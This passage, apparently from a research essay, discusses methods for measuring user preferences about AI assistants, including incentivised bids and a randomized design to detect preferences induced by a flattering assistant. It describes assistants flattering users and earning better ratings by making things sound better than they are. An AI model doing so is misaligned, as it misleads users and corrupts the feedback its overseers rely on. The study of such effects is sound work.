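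Survey answers can also be idealised. On average, PRISM's participants rated the importance of helpfulness at 90 out of 100 and factuality at 89, but they might have answered differently if they had to give up one for the other. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) also warns that PRISM's written descriptions are "top of mind" preferences, influenced by what participants had recently seen in the media.

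Describing a preference in writing also takes skill. In an experiment by Ellis and Huang (2026), *Should I State or Should I Show?*, as few as two choices were as predictive as a prompt in which people described their preferences. People often picked the less accurate of the two methods to convey what they wanted. The predictive result favours choices, but a habit that affects all of someone's choices also makes them easier to predict from each other, even if the person would rather not have the habit.

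### Choosing again with evidence or after a delay

A researcher can give people evidence about two responses and ask them to choose again. Suppose 70% first choose response A, and 40% still do after learning that it contains a serious error. Some of the 30-point drop may come from the repeated question, which people may take as a hint that they chose wrongly. If A's share falls from 70% to 65% in a group that is asked twice but receives no new evidence, the evidence accounts for 25 points.

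The main danger is that evidence can persuade people as well as inform them. A researcher who lists only A's faults will move people towards B even if B is worse. A fairer experiment would have an independent expert review both responses. It would also tell a random group about a trivial error in A, such as a misspelling, instead of a serious one. If this group abandons A as readily as people who learned about the serious error, both groups are probably following the researcher's hint.

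The consequences of a response are often better evidence than an expert's review, but they can take months to appear. *RLHS* (2025) proposes simulating them. An AI model predicts what the user would do after reading a response and what would happen next, and the evaluator sees this prediction before judging the response. Assistants trained on these judgments were much better aligned with users' interests. The simulation may be wrong, but its errors don't depend on what the assistant tells the user, so the assistant can't earn a better rating by making things sound better than they are. But if the simulation always missed a certain kind of harm, the evaluator's judgments wouldn't account for it.

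Asking users after they have seen the real consequences avoids this problem. It would have helped in the Microsoft writing experiment, where people rated a planning tool before anyone had responded to their briefs. The delay also gives an impulse time to pass. But a user's needs may change in the meantime, and people who stop using the product may not return to answer.

Later judgments can also be rationalisations. In *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance* (2026), people said that urgency mattered most in whether they wanted AI help, but it had almost no relation to their choices. They mentioned urgency in 20% of the reasons they gave while choosing and in 66% of their reflections afterwards. These figures aren't directly comparable, because someone who mentioned urgency for a fifth of their choices could fairly include it in a summary of all of them. Still, the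 reflections matched people's choices less closely than the reasons they gave at the time. Asking people to make the choice again is safer than asking why they made it.

### Paying for access

Asking people to give up money for an option tests how much they want it. *Can AI Chat Replace Traditional Search?* (2026) had participants use chat or ordinary search to find a live event, then choose between a ticket to it and cash amounts from $0 to $50 in $5 steps. The researchers could carry out any of these choices in a lottery, so participants had a reason to answer each one honestly. Someone who takes the ticket over $20 but not over $25 values it at between $20 and $25. Someone who prefers $5 to the ticket can't have liked the event much, even though they had just selected it.

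Researchers can also ask for a bid, using a method named after Becker, DeGroot and Marschak. The participant states the most they would pay, and the researcher sets a price that the bid can't affect. If the bid is at least as high as the price, the participant pays the price and gets the item. Participants therefore do best by bidding exactly what the item is worth to them. Suppose a week with an assistant is worth $6 to someone. If they bid $4 and the price is $5, they miss the chance to buy it for less than it is worth to them, and if they bid $8 and the price is $7, they pay $1 more than it is worth to them. In PRISM-X, Kirk and colleagues used this method to ask for bids on weekly subscriptions to four assistants, after testing whether participants understood the rules.

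Such tests are worthwhile because people often misunderstand the method. In *Misconceptions and Game Form Recognition*, Cason and Plott (2014) reported an experiment in which they already knew what participants should prefer, and the method failed to measure it. They concluded that some participants had misunderstood the kind of game they were playing. A researcher who didn't know the right answer could easily have mistaken these errors for unusual preferences.

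A bid can also depend on more than how much someone likes the assistant. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026), participants bid for the chance to use an AI tool on a task that paid $0.50 if they succeeded. If we ignore attitudes to risk, a bid of $0.25 implies that a participant expected to succeed about half the time. Someone who liked the tool but doubted their own ability would bid less. Bids for a subscription also depend on income and free alternatives, so a student who bids $3 may like the assistant more than a lawyer who bids $10.

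The bids also need real consequences. In *Artificial Aesthetics*, participants could spend a $15 allowance on access to the model whose writing they preferred. *Artificial Aesthetics* describes these bids as hypothetical or weakly incentivised, and therefore cautions against concluding from the results that people place no value on more attractive writing.

Even an honest bid doesn't show where the preference came from. Someone who has become attached to a flattering assistant may bid more for it than they would have before using it.

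### Separating prior from induced preferences

Researchers can test whether an assistant produced a preference by combining several of these standards with random assignment. A few studies come close to doing this. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) asked people whether they would rather discuss an emotional experience with a human or an AI, then randomly assigned them to one or the other. Participants chose again after a five-minute conversation.

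People rated the AI's support above a human's only if they had originally chosen the AI. But talking to the AI made people more willing to choose it in future, whether or not they had wanted it at first. This may be partly because participants had expected humans to be more supportive and learned that the AI was better than they thought. In a separate 28-day study of 981 people, daily conversations with an AI shifted preferences away from humans, but only when the conversations became personal.

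*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) uses a similar sequence for decisions with real money, such as how much of $3 to give to another person. Participants report which way they are leaning, talk to a chatbot, and later choose between the same chatbot and a different one for a future task.

In Kirk and colleagues' four-week trial of friendly and cold chatbots, people's desire for AI companionship ended 5.8 points higher on a 100-point scale with the friendly versions than with the cold ones, after adjusting for their starting levels. In a parallel trial with a single conversation, the difference a month later was 1.3 points, too small to distinguish from zero. Repeated use therefore seems to matter, and a one-session test could miss the effect.

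A full design for the earlier example of essay reviews would have five steps:

1. Ask students whether they want reviews that mainly praise or mainly criticise, using concrete examples. Leave out a random group, in case answering the question affects what people choose later.
2. Randomly give half of the students a flattering assistant for two weeks and the other half a plain one.
3. Show every student two reviews of a new draft, one praising and one critical, with the sides random and the names hidden. Record the choice.
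4. Tell a random half what an examiner thought of the draft and how often each type of reviewer praises weak essays. Give the rest neutral information of the same length.
5. Ask everyone to choose again.

Suppose 30% of students said beforehand that they wanted praise. The table gives the share who choose praise before and after learning what the examiner thought.

| Flattering assistant | Plain assistant | Likely meaning |
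|---|---|---|
| 30%, then 30% | 30%, then 30% | Choices match what students said, and the assistant had no effect |
| 60%, then 60% | 60%, then 60% | Students want more praise than they admit, whichever assistant they used |
| 60%, then 30% | 60%, then 30% | The praising review misled students in both groups |
| 60%, then 30% | 30%, then 30% | The flattering assistant induced a preference that relied on missing information |
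| 60%, then 60% | 30%, then 30% | The flattering assistant induced a preference that the information doesn't remove |

Comparing the groups identifies the induced preference. In the second row, twice as many students choose praise as said they wanted it, and a researcher without the plain group might wrongly attribute this to the assistant. In the last two rows, the assistant accounts for the 30-point difference in students' first choices. The neutral information tests whether the examiner's opinion affected students' choices. If neutral information also lowers the share from 60% to 30%, students were probably reacting to being asked again rather than to the examiner's opinion.

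Students' stated preferences help show whose choices changed. Suppose that 90% of the students who said they wanted praise choose it in both groups. To match the totals in the fourth row, 47% of those who said they wanted criticism must then choose praise after using the flattering assistant, compared with 4% after using the plain one. The flattering assistant therefore led about 43 in every 100 of these students to choose praise. Comparing each student's choice only with their earlier answer would have given 47, because it would have included the 4 who would have chosen praise anyway.

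To have an 80% chance of detecting a smaller effect, such as a rise from 30% to 40%, the researchers would need about 353 students in each group to finish. In the four-week chatbot trial, 89% of participants finished. At that rate, the researchers would need to recruit about 397 students per group. As with randomized defaults, they should also include students who stopped using their assistant, since those who dislike flattery may be the first to quit.

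The last row of the table is the hardest to interpret. The students may have come to enjoy praise for its own sake, or they may have correctly learned something from using the flattering assistant, for example that they write more when they feel encouraged. The researchers could ask them again after a few weeks without either assistant. If the share choosing praise fell back to 30%, the preference would seem to depend on recent use, but if it stayed at 60%, the preference would have lasted after the students stopped using the assistant.
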